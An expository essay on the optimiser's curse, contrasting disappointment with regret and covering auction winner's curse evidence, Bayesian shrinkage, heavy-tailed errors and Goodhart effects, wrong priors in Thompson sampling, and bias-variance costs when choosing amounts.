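# The optimiser's curse and whether to optimise less when the model is simplified

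## The optimiser's curse, regret and the rules compared

The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions. It arises wherever people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest, such as when comparing oil fields, drug candidates, charities or versions of a web page. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts had not properly understood it. A natural reaction is to optimise less hard by making the estimates less extreme, spreading the money across several options, settling for something good enough, or staying with what already works. A rule that prevents disappointment does not necessarily lose less value than plain maximising.

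Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options, all of which are truly worth zero, and the estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the highest estimate tends to include a large upward error. An analyst who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, even though none of the estimates is biased. The shortfall grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so if the estimates of three equally good projects have a standard deviation of $10 million, the winner will fall short of its forecast by $8.5 million on average.

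The average shortfall grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. In Smith and Winkler's table, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), it is 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2.04. The chance that the winning estimate is too high rises faster than the average shortfall. The winning estimate is too high unless every estimate falls below the true value. According to *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a textbook chapter on auctions, the highest of five independent estimates is therefore too high 97% of the time, and the highest of ten 99.9% of the time.

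The size of the optimiser's curse depends on how independent the errors in the estimates are. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always go the same way, the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average shortfall disappears. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, so they share much of their error. Shared error can still make any single forecast badly wrong, but it does not change how the options rank.

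None of this depends on normal distributions. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $k$ the option that is truly best. Then, in the short proof that Ben-Haim sets out,

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_k\;\ge\;V_k-\mu_k .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $k$, and the right one because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The last term averages zero over the errors, because the true values alone determine which option is $k$, so picking it out does not bias its estimate. The first term therefore averages at least zero, and strictly more than zero whenever there is some chance that another option's estimate exceeds the estimate of $k$, which in practice is nearly always. The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased.

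The average shortfall is largest when the options' true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also gave the three options true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, and found that the shortfall drops as $\Delta$ grows, because the truly best option is chosen more often and its own estimate is unbiased. The 2006 article gave wrong figures for this decline, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted the problem. At a spacing of one standard deviation the shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22, so the curse fades much more slowly than the article suggested. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduced the old figures twelve years after the correction.

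### Disappointment and regret

The shortfall so far goes by the name of disappointment: the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. Regret is something else. It is the value obtained under some benchmark minus the value that the decision maker's rule obtained, and until a better benchmark comes along the benchmark is the truly best option. In the opening example disappointment averages 0.85 and regret is exactly zero, since all three options are worth the same and no choice among them could have been wrong. (Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for what is here disappointment, so the words need watching from one source to the next.)

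Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with an identity that is easy to check by cancelling terms:

$$\underbrace{V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}}_{\text{disappointment}}=\underbrace{(V_{i^*}-\mu_k)}_{\text{overestimate against the best option}}+\underbrace{(\mu_k-\mu_{i^*})}_{\text{regret}}$$

The same terms appear in the proof. The middle term cannot average less than zero, so average disappointment is at least as large as average regret. It can be much larger, and one cannot be worked out from the other. The table below takes Smith and Winkler's spaced options and adds a column for average regret, calculated from the same normal distributions by multiplying the probability of each wrong choice by the value lost by making it, then adding the results.

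| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Disappointment as corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the top option | Regret against the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

As the options move further apart, disappointment falls steadily, while regret rises from zero to about a third of a standard deviation and then falls. Mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal, but they do almost no harm. As the gap grows, each mistake does more harm but mistakes become rarer, so regret is greatest at intermediate gaps. Someone who judges a selection process by how far its winners fall short of forecast will therefore worry most when the options are nearly equal, which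 is when the choice matters least.

The table also suggests what went wrong in the founding paper of 2006. In every row, the published figure equals the corrected disappointment minus the regret, and this difference is the middle term of the identity. Smith and Winkler attribute the error to their simulation model and give no details, but the simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) calls the middle term a selection premium and shows that it is largest when the options tie and vanishes when one clearly leads.

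Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". In his example, a decision tree, chance first determines which of several situations a person is in, and the person then picks the better-looking of two options. Each pick may be as good as the information allows, but someone who values the whole tree by adding up the winning estimates from all the branches will overvalue it.

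Berman and colleagues' simulations support the same conclusion. They simulated 20,000 two-arm experiments for each setting, with 20 to 100 participants per experiment, and compared methods for correcting the winner's estimate. When the arms were equal or close, cross-fitting best predicted the winner's true performance. This method chooses the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. To keep regret low, they recommend the uncorrected estimates whenever the arms differ at all, because regret depends only on which arm is chosen and the uncorrected method uses all the data to choose it. When the arms are equal, they list the choice of method for regret as "Does not matter".

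This is good evidence that removing disappointment and choosing better are separate problems. It is weaker evidence that plain maximising is hard to beat, because the set-up favours it. The two arms are the same size and have equally noisy outcomes, so pulling both averages towards their midpoint leaves the same arm ahead and cannot change the choice.

They get that chance once the estimates differ in reliability, most commonly in a comparison with something familiar. Suppose the three worthless options are joined by a fourth, a default known to be worth 0.5. An analyst who takes estimates at face value drops the default whenever one of the three estimates exceeds 0.5. That happens about 67% of the time and loses 0.5 each time, so average regret is 0.33. Here the inflated estimate does lead to a bad decision, because it is compared with a value that isn't inflated. The same problem arises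 when someone asks whether the best new project justifies its cost, or whether the winning variant beats the current one by enough to justify switching.

### The winner's curse in auctions

Several researchers described the effect before it had its present name. In 1971 Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that the firm that wins a drilling lease tends to be the one whose experts guessed too high, and gave this as a reason for oil companies' poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico. K. C. Brown made the corresponding point about capital budgeting in 1974. Because a company adopts projects with high forecasts and drops those with low ones, the forecasts for the adopted projects will look too optimistic afterwards even if the forecasters had no bias. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March, writing about organisations in general,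 called the gap between outcome and expectation "postdecision surprise", a phrase Smith and Winkler later used in their subtitle.

The winner's curse is the auction version of the optimiser's curse. The arithmetic is the same, but the bidder's own estimate helps to set the price. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, therefore distinguishes two outcomes for a winner. The lease may be worth less than the experts estimated, which is disappointing but can still leave the firm with a profit. Or it may be worth less than the bid, in which case the firm loses money it would have kept by not bidding. Estimates in this industry varied enormously. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. Capen and his co-authors wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill".

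Thaler reports two studies of the Gulf leases, which reached different conclusions about whether the oil companies lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) looked at 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, discounting at 12.5%. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) discounted at 5% in real terms and concluded that the firms would have made profits even if oil prices had stayed flat. The second study also came closer to measuring regret. For each of 18 firms or groups of firms, it calculated the single multiplier that would have earned the most if applied to all of the firm's bids, with other firms' bids unchanged. The multiplier was below one for twelve of them, the median was 0.68, and Texaco's was 0.15, which suggests overbidding. But each multiplier was chosen because it did best on a noisy record, so the profits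 it would have brought are probably somewhat exaggerated, for the same reason that the winning bidders tended to have overestimated what their leases were worth.

Laboratory evidence is cleaner because the experimenter knows the true value. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01. In another of their problems, a buyer bids for a company whose value to its present owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and sells only if the bid covers it. Most subjects reason that the company is worth $50 on average, hence $75 to them, and bid between the two. But if the owner accepts a bid of $B$, the company is worth $B/2$ on average to the owner and $3B/4$ to the buyer, so every positive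 bid loses money on average. With feedback over twenty rounds, 5 of 69 students worked this out.

In the company problem, the owner accepts a bid of $B$ with probability $B/100$, and the buyer then loses $B/4$ on average. The expected loss is therefore about $14 a share on a bid of $75 and about $6 on a bid of $50. Bidding cautiously reduces the loss, but a buyer who considers what the owner's acceptance would imply bids nothing and avoids it. She does so because she has maximised the expected value given that she wins, not because she has optimised less.

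### The benchmark

It is fairer to judge a decision rule against the best that anybody could do with the same information than against the best option, which nobody can be sure of finding from noisy estimates. The economist Charles Manski (2019), building on Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s, defines a decision rule in *Econometrics for Decision Making* as any function from the data one might see to the action one takes, so a rule need not estimate anything. To judge a rule, one fixes it in advance and asks how well it does on average across the samples that might turn up, in each state that the world might be in.

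The Bayes-optimal policy is the rule with the highest expected value under the full, correct prior and model. In Manski's notation, with $w$ for welfare, $s$ for the state of the world, $\psi$ for the data, $c(\psi)$ for the action taken on seeing them and $\pi$ for the prior probabilities of the states, it solves

$$\max_{c(\cdot)}\int E_s\{w[c(\psi),s]\}\,d\pi .$$

In practice, the decision maker updates the prior $\pi$ on whatever data arrive and takes the action with the highest average value over the states that remain possible. Manski allows $\pi$ to be anyone's subjective opinion. The benchmark more strictly assumes that $\pi$ matches how the cases really arise. An experimenter can arrange this in a simulation, but almost nobody can claim it outside one.

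Most people instead use plug-in optimisation, which Manski calls as-if optimisation. They fit a model, obtain one estimate $\hat s$ of the state, and choose the action that maximises $w(c,\hat s)$ as though the estimate were the truth. The usual defence is that this rule is easy to compute and that, with enough data and a correct model, the estimate will converge to the truth. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) rightly argues that neither point proves the rule performs well with the sample someone has.

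A plug-in estimate can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. Overfitting means the model has fitted chance features of one sample. Suppose a researcher fits a very flexible curve to the responses of ten patients at various doses. The curve may peak at some dose only because one patient there happened to recover quickly, and a hundred more patients would flatten the peak. Misspecification means the model cannot represent the truth however much data there is. Suppose the real response rises with the dose and then falls, but the trial covered only low doses and the researcher fits a straight line. The line slopes upwards, so the plug-in choice is the largest dose available. A million more patients at low doses would only make the estimate of the slope more precise.

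Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that earlier work on the curse dealt with random noise in correctly specified models. They add that regularisation (deliberately damping a flexible model), the standard protection against overfitting, introduces systematic errors of its own where data are thin. The proof given earlier does not cover these cases, because it assumed unbiased estimates. An error of the same size for every option leaves the ranking unchanged, but if the errors differ, a search for the highest prediction will tend to favour the options the model overestimates most.

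A rule can beat plug-in optimisation without beating the Bayes-optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the best of all functions from data to action, so a cautious rule can at most match it on average. Plug-in optimisation maximises value under one estimated state rather than expected value, so a cautious rule can improve on it.

In a small example, a company has a default worth zero and must decide whether to switch to a proposed replacement. Because the default is already well tuned, the true values of such replacements are normally distributed around −1, with a standard deviation of one. The company's test measures each value with an error whose standard deviation is also one. The plug-in rule, which switches whenever the test result is above zero, yields −0.02 on average, worse than the zero from never switching. Requiring a result of at least 0.5 yields +0.016. The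 Bayes-optimal policy estimates the replacement's value as the midpoint between the test result and −1, so it switches only when the result exceeds 1, and yields +0.025.

The case for caution fails, however, if replacements average +1 instead of −1. The plug-in rule then yields 0.98 and never switching yields zero. Never switching therefore does 0.98 worse than the plug-in rule, whereas it did 0.02 better when the average was −1. That advantage came entirely from a fact about replacements that the plug-in rule ignored, and a company that did not know which average applied could not have known whether to avoid switching.

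### Three kinds of less aggressive rule

A less aggressive rule is any rule that follows the estimated optimum less closely than plug-in optimisation does. These rules vary, so it helps to group them by what, if anything, the decision maker still maximises.

Some rules correct the estimates but leave the maximisation unchanged. The main example is shrinkage, in which the analyst pulls each estimate towards a prior mean or a common value, pulling noisier estimates more strongly, and then chooses the option with the highest corrected estimate. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is a rule of this kind, as is the midpoint calculation in the company example, where the corrected estimate is the correct posterior mean and the rule is the Bayes-optimal policy.

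Other rules maximise a different criterion. Pessimism ranks options by a lower bound on their value. Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. Bastani and colleagues list several recent methods for learning policies from data that take similar approaches. Some maximise a conservative bound on the improvement, and others penalise any departure from the existing policy. Ben-Haim's "robust satisficing" is also a form of maximisation, despite its name. The decision maker sets a required value, then picks the option that would still meet it under the largest errors in the estimates, which maximises tolerance for error instead of value.

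The remaining rules involve no maximisation over the options. One is satisficing in the ordinary sense, where a person accepts an option that meets a set standard and stops looking. Others are keeping the default whatever the test shows, dividing a budget equally among everything on a shortlist, and drawing at random from the options that meet some standard. Diversifying involves maximisation if an investor uses a risk-adjusted formula to spread her money, but not if she splits it evenly out of habit.

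Only these last rules should be called non-optimising. The label has to refer to what the decision maker actually computes, because any rule maximises some function (keeping the default maximises a score of one for the default and zero for everything else). The label is a poor guide to results, because a rule that skips the computation can still match the benchmark. In the company example, if replacements averaged −10, the Bayes-optimal policy would be to switch only on a test result above 10, which would practically never occur. The manager who never opened the test report would then do as well as the ideal Bayesian.

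## Bayesian corrections and when they change the choice

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about an option's value instead of as the value itself, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". Unlike plug-in optimisation, this requires a prior and an error distribution. The prior is a probability distribution for the true values that the analyst sets before she sees the estimates. The error distribution describes how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. She uses Bayes' rule to combine both with the estimates $V=(V_1,\dots,V_n)$ and calculate each option's posterior mean, $\hat\mu_i=E[\mu_i\mid V]$, which is the average of its possible true values weighted by their probabilities given the estimates. She then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

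Call the chosen option $b$. Once the estimates are in, $b$ and $\hat\mu_b$ are both fixed, so

$$E[\mu_b-\hat\mu_b\mid V]=E[\mu_b\mid V]-\hat\mu_b=0 .$$

This holds for every possible set of estimates, so expected disappointment is zero if the prior and the error distribution are correct.

Picking the option with the highest posterior mean does not bring the curse back. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the remedy, objected that it should, since posterior means are only a new batch of estimates. But they are unbiased in a different sense from raw estimates. A raw estimate is right on average over repeated studies of an option with a given true value, and this stops being true when the option is picked for having the highest estimate. A posterior mean is right on average over all the cases in which the analyst would see these same estimates. Her choice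 depends only on those estimates, so she learns nothing more about an option's value from having chosen it.

Choosing by posterior mean also yields at least as much value on average, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves in one line. If $i^*$ is again the option with the highest raw estimate, then

$$E[\mu_b]-E[\mu_{i^*}]=E[\hat\mu_b-\hat\mu_{i^*}]\ge 0,$$

since no option has a higher posterior mean than $b$. This is the Bayes-optimal policy for a single choice. It gains something over plug-in optimisation only if the two rules sometimes pick different options, and in many textbook cases they never do.

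### Equal precision leaves the ranking alone

Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate of option $i$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat\mu_i=m+\alpha_i\,(V_i-m),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction. If every estimate has the same error variance, every $\alpha_i$ is the same. All the estimates then move the same fraction of the way towards the prior mean, so their order cannot change. The correction lowers the value the analyst should expect from the top option but doesn't change which option to choose.

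Eric Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a team that runs 2,000 randomised trials of different interventions. The interventions' true qualities have a standard deviation of one, and so does the noise in each trial. If the average quality is zero, the Bayesian correction halves every result. The best of the 2,000 results will be about 4.9 on average, of which about 2.4 is the intervention's true quality and the rest is luck. The correction doesn't change the choice, because no other intervention has a higher expected quality.

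The ranking also stays the same if the analyst doesn't know the prior mean $m$, because the estimates are still all shrunk towards one common target. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, Smith and Winkler suggest using a weighted average of her best guess at $m$ and the mean of the estimates as that target.

The correction can change the ranking when the options come from populations with different averages. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half for two drugs. The first scores 12 in its trial but belongs to a class of drugs that averages 2, so its posterior mean is 7. The second scores 10 and belongs to a class that averages 8, so its posterior mean is 9 and it overtakes the first. The previous section's comparison with a well-known default was an extreme case of this.

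### Unequal precision can reverse it

The ranking can also change when the estimates differ in precision. Suppose both options have a prior mean of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 5. A careful study of option A gives an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 1, and a quick look at option B gives 14 with an error standard deviation of 10. For A, $\alpha=25/26$ and the posterior mean is 9.8. For B, $\alpha=25/125$ and the posterior mean is 6.8. Plug-in optimisation chooses B, which is worse on average than the Bayes-optimal choice, A, by 3.0. B would be the better choice only if its estimate exceeded 29.

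Another commenter on the blog post built a small example with real random numbers. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labelled with an estimate of how many. The first box is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine each hold 45 coins, and the commenter made their labels by adding the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to that number. The labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Plug-in optimisation takes the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the first box holds.

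Someone who knew about the dice could have worked out the right choice from the labels alone. The difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would therefore produce almost all the spread in the labels, so the true contents probably vary little and $\alpha$ is only about 0.07. Shrinking the nine labels towards their mean of 48.6 turns the 60 into 49.4, just below the certain 50. Nine boxes give only a very rough estimate of a variance, so the method might have failed with other rolls. Still, an analyst with several comparable options can estimate part of the prior from the options themselves, which statisticians call empirical Bayes.

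### When a higher estimate is worse news

An analyst often doesn't know which of her estimates are noisy, but the size of an estimate is a clue to its reliability. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nine in ten studies have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The rest went wrong somewhere, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The studies aren't labelled as good or bad. Bayes' rule gives the following.

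| Estimate | Probability that the study is a bad one | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 44% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

An option with an estimate of 6 has a much lower expected value than one with an estimate of 3. A good study would almost never produce a 6, so the estimate very probably came from a bad study, which gives almost no information about the option. The posterior mean is highest, at about 1.35, when the estimate is near 3.3. Among a hundred such options, the highest estimate will typically be around 15, and the option with that estimate is worth about 0.15 on average. There will usually also be an option with an estimate near 3, which is worth about 1.3 on average.

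The reversal in this example comes from the shape of the error distribution, since all the options have the same prior and the same error distribution. If the errors are independent of the true values and their log density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution, the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises, whatever the prior. The mixture of good and bad studies makes the log density non-concave, so a higher estimate can have a lower posterior mean.

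In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) found the same pattern in a model of success, where the highest performers need not have the highest expected ability. According to *A normative theory of luck*, this happens because exceptional success tends to occur in settings where early success strongly reinforces itself, and early luck can outweigh merit there. A record-breaking result is therefore mainly evidence of the kind of setting the performer was in.

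Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term fixed for life. Each period, newcomers replaced the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed. When luck followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fade very slowly, the share rose at first and then fell almost to its initial 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

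The reversal follows from the two luck distributions. With normal luck, a firm with a performance of 3 is skilled with probability 92%, and a firm with a performance of 10 almost certainly is. When the tail of the luck distribution fades slowly, the probability peaks at 72% for a performance of about 1.6, then drops to 67% at 3 and 55% at 10. When luck was redrawn every period in a further run, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions. Strict selection did harm only because each round repeated the same test. If a second, independent test of a suspiciously good result is possible, it is a better remedy than selecting less strictly.

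People who know they are being judged can deliberately add noise to their results. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) models a principal, such as an employer, deciding whether to keep an agent who can alter how noisy his own results are. In equilibrium, she keeps him only if his result falls in an intermediate range, and she is suspicious of extreme results in either direction.

### Heavy-tailed errors

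How far this can go depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study someone who accepts only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold $t$, and ask what happens to their average true value as $t$ grows. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) The estimate is the true value $\mu$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, later published the two results with proofs:

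$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[\mu\mid \mu+\varepsilon\ge t]=\begin{cases}E[\mu] & \text{if the errors have much heavier tails than the values,}\\[2pt] \infty & \text{if the errors have light tails and the values have no upper limit.}\end{cases}$$

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows. The first result requires a slightly stronger property, which is that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. It also requires the values' tail to be thinner than the errors' tail by more than a factor of $t$. Under these conditions, the strictest possible selection is no better than picking at random.

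An estimate can exceed a high threshold because the option is good, because the error is lucky, or through some of each. When value and error are both normally distributed, very large values and very large errors are so rare that a high estimate most likely combines a moderate amount of each, so stricter selection still raises the value of the chosen option somewhat. When errors are heavy-tailed, a high estimate is by far most likely to come from one enormous error. Thomas and Kwa give an example between these cases, in which a little selection raises the average value and more selection lowers it again.

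The results concern only the limit, so an analyst can lose nearly all the benefit of selection even when the tails are light. The mixture of good and bad studies in the table has light tails by this definition, and the posterior mean starts to rise again once the estimate passes about 7. But it rises by only about 0.01 per unit, so the estimate would have to reach about 137 to give the same posterior mean as an estimate of 3.3.

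There is little direct evidence on which kind of error people face. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score text to help train chatbots. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model. On 30,000 random strings, the smaller model's scores were normal and the larger model's were ambiguous. However, the study measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

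The independence assumption is the weaker part of the argument. Thomas and Kwa themselves point out that more complicated plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to assess, so large errors tend to occur where the stakes are large. A reviewer of their post made the stronger objection that a measure usually works well in the circumstances that led people to adopt it, but elsewhere may be unrelated to what they want, or even opposed to it. Selecting on the estimate is on average never worse than picking at random when errors are independent, but it can be worse when they are not, even if the assessor is unbiased.

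An analyst who uses the right error distribution passes over the option with an estimate of 6 because its posterior mean is low. She is still maximising expected value, like the buyer who bids nothing in the company problem.

### Correcting the forecast without a prior

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey (2024), three econometricians, correct the winner's estimate without any prior in *Inference on Winners*. They take as given that the option with the highest estimate has won and ask what its estimate then says about its true value. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate must have exceeded the runner-up's, which they treat as a cut-off $L$. The winner's estimate $V$ therefore comes from a normal distribution with everything below $L$ removed. Their corrected value is the $\mu$ for which $V$ would be the median of that truncated distribution, which with an error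 of standard deviation one means solving

$$\frac{1-\Phi(V-\mu)}{1-\Phi(L-\mu)}=\frac12 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corrected value is then too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are.

Suppose the winner's estimate is 3. The correction is negligible if the runner-up is at 0, but the corrected value falls to 1.9 if the runner-up is at 2.5, and to −3.8 if the runner-up is at 2.9. Few people would accept that last figure as a forecast. A narrow win is weak evidence about how good the winner is, and a method whose estimate must be equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true value, can make a very large correction in response. Andrews and his co-authors therefore also offer a hybrid version, which keeps the corrected value inside a band around all the estimates that is wide enough to contain every true value with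 high probability.

When the estimates are equally precise and share a common prior, the correction doesn't change which option to choose. The winner's corrected estimate of 1.9 is below the runner-up's 2.5, but that is no reason to switch, because the 2.5 hasn't been corrected. The correction is useful after the choice, such as when budgeting for the winner or deciding whether it is worth its cost.

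### What a wrong prior costs

Smith and Winkler's guarantee of zero disappointment depends on the analyst's prior matching the way true values arise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* makes this point with an apparent paradox. Under a very wide prior, the posterior means are nearly equal to the raw estimates, yet choosing by the raw estimates is supposed to lead to disappointment and choosing by the posterior means is not. If the true values are as spread out as the prior implies, there is hardly any disappointment to remove, as with the widely spaced options in the previous section. But if an analyst adopts a wide prior only because she knows little about the true values, it does not protect her from disappointment.

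A wrong prior can also lower the true value of the option chosen. Suppose again that one option is measured with an error of 1 and another with an error of 10, and that the true values actually have mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The table gives averages over all possible estimates, calculated from the normal distributions.

| What the analyst assumes | Average disappointment | Regret against the Bayes-optimal policy |
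|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken at face value | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Correct prior (mean 5, standard deviation 5) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard deviation 2.5 instead of 5 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation 10 instead of 5 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| Mean 0 instead of 5 | −1.11 | 0.47 |
| Mean 10 instead of 5 | 3.09 | 0.47 |
| Mean 15 instead of 5 | 7.40 | 1.36 |

If the spread of the prior is wrong by a factor of two, the correction keeps most of its benefit. An error of one standard deviation in the prior's centre is almost as harmful as making no correction, and an error of two is far more harmful. For example, an analyst who believes that a typical option is worth 15 will think a well-measured option is poor if its estimate is 10, and will choose the less well-measured option instead. If both options had the same error, these mistakes would do no harm, because the ranking would not change.

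The analyst who assumes a mean of 0 loses exactly as much as the one who assumes a mean of 10. On average, the first analyst's outcomes exceed the forecasts by 1.11, while the second's fall short by 3.09. Comparing outcomes with forecasts would therefore favour the first analyst, even though both choose equally well.

Errors in the prior can build up when each choice determines what the decision maker learns next. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study this for Thompson sampling, a popular rule for repeated choices such as which article to show a website visitor. In each round it draws one possible set of true values at random from the posterior and takes the option that is best in that draw. Let $H$ be the number of rounds, $B$ the largest possible gap between the options' mean rewards, and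 $\epsilon$ the total variation distance between the true prior and the assumed one, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The total reward with the wrong prior then differs from the total with the right prior by at most

$$2H^2\epsilon B .$$

The bound grows with the square of $H$ because the number of rounds affects both the chance of a changed action and the loss that follows. In each round, the wrong prior has a chance of up to $2\epsilon$ of changing the action, so the chance of any change over $H$ rounds is up to $2H\epsilon$. A change can then affect what the rule learns and reduce the reward in up to $H$ rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is of this order, so no general bound of lower order exists for Thompson sampling.

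With rewards between 0 and 1, ten rounds and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 10. Over a hundred rounds, it gives 200 out of a possible 100, so it is uninformative. The bound also compares Thompson sampling under the wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the correct one, so it does not measure regret against the Bayes-optimal policy. Thompson sampling deliberately randomises, and a wrong prior can improve its results by luck.

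A policy that fully optimises under the wrong prior has a better guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, replacing one prior by the other changes the expected total of any fixed policy by at most $HB\epsilon$. The policy that is best under the wrong prior therefore falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy by at most $2HB\epsilon$, which is 0.2 in the ten-round example. So a slightly wrong prior is not in itself a reason to optimise less. The error must be very small, though, because moving the prior mean of both options from 5 to 10, as in the table, already makes $\epsilon$ about 0.52.

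The guarantee also does not cover every method that uses a prior. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule that always takes a particular option whenever the prior gives it a nonzero chance of being the best. A tiny change in the prior can reverse the rule's behaviour.

Someone who faces many similar problems can learn the prior from the earlier ones. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, each problem had six options and ten rounds, and the values of the first three options were strongly correlated, as were those of the last three. They compared Thompson sampling under the true prior, under a wrong prior that treated all six options as independent and alike, and under priors learned from earlier problems. Both methods of learning the prior soon did better than the wrong prior. Learning only each option's average value led to performance that levelled off well below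 that of the true prior, while also learning the correlations brought performance close to it after 5,000 problems of exploration. In their theoretical results, halving the error in the prior takes about four times as many past problems. A company that has run thousands of product tests has enough past problems to learn from, but someone making a one-off decision does not, and some critics of expected-value reasoning argue that no good prior is available in that case.

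## How estimation noise makes full optimisation costly

The corrections so far concerned which option to choose. Many decisions are instead about amounts, such as how much money to put into a fund, how large a dose to give, or how many units to order. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction cannot change which option ranks first, but it does change the amount chosen. When choosing an amount, a decision maker can lose badly by acting fully on unbiased estimates, even when her model is correct.

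### Bias and variance

Let $\hat x$ be the amount a rule picks from the data and $x^*$ the amount that is truly best. The average squared distance between them has two parts:

$$E[(\hat x-x^*)^2]=\underbrace{(E[\hat x]-x^*)^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{E[(\hat x-E[\hat x])^2]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

To see this, write the distance as $(\hat x-E[\hat x])+(E[\hat x]-x^*)$ and square it. The cross term averages zero.

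The same formula applies to decisions, because value is nearly flat around a smooth maximum. If $k$ measures how sharply value curves there, the regret from choosing $\hat x$ instead of the optimum $x^*$ is about $\tfrac{k}{2}(\hat x-x^*)^2$, so average regret is about $\tfrac{k}{2}$ times the sum of squared bias and variance. A rule that always picks one unit too little has about the same average regret as an unbiased rule whose picks have a standard deviation of one unit.

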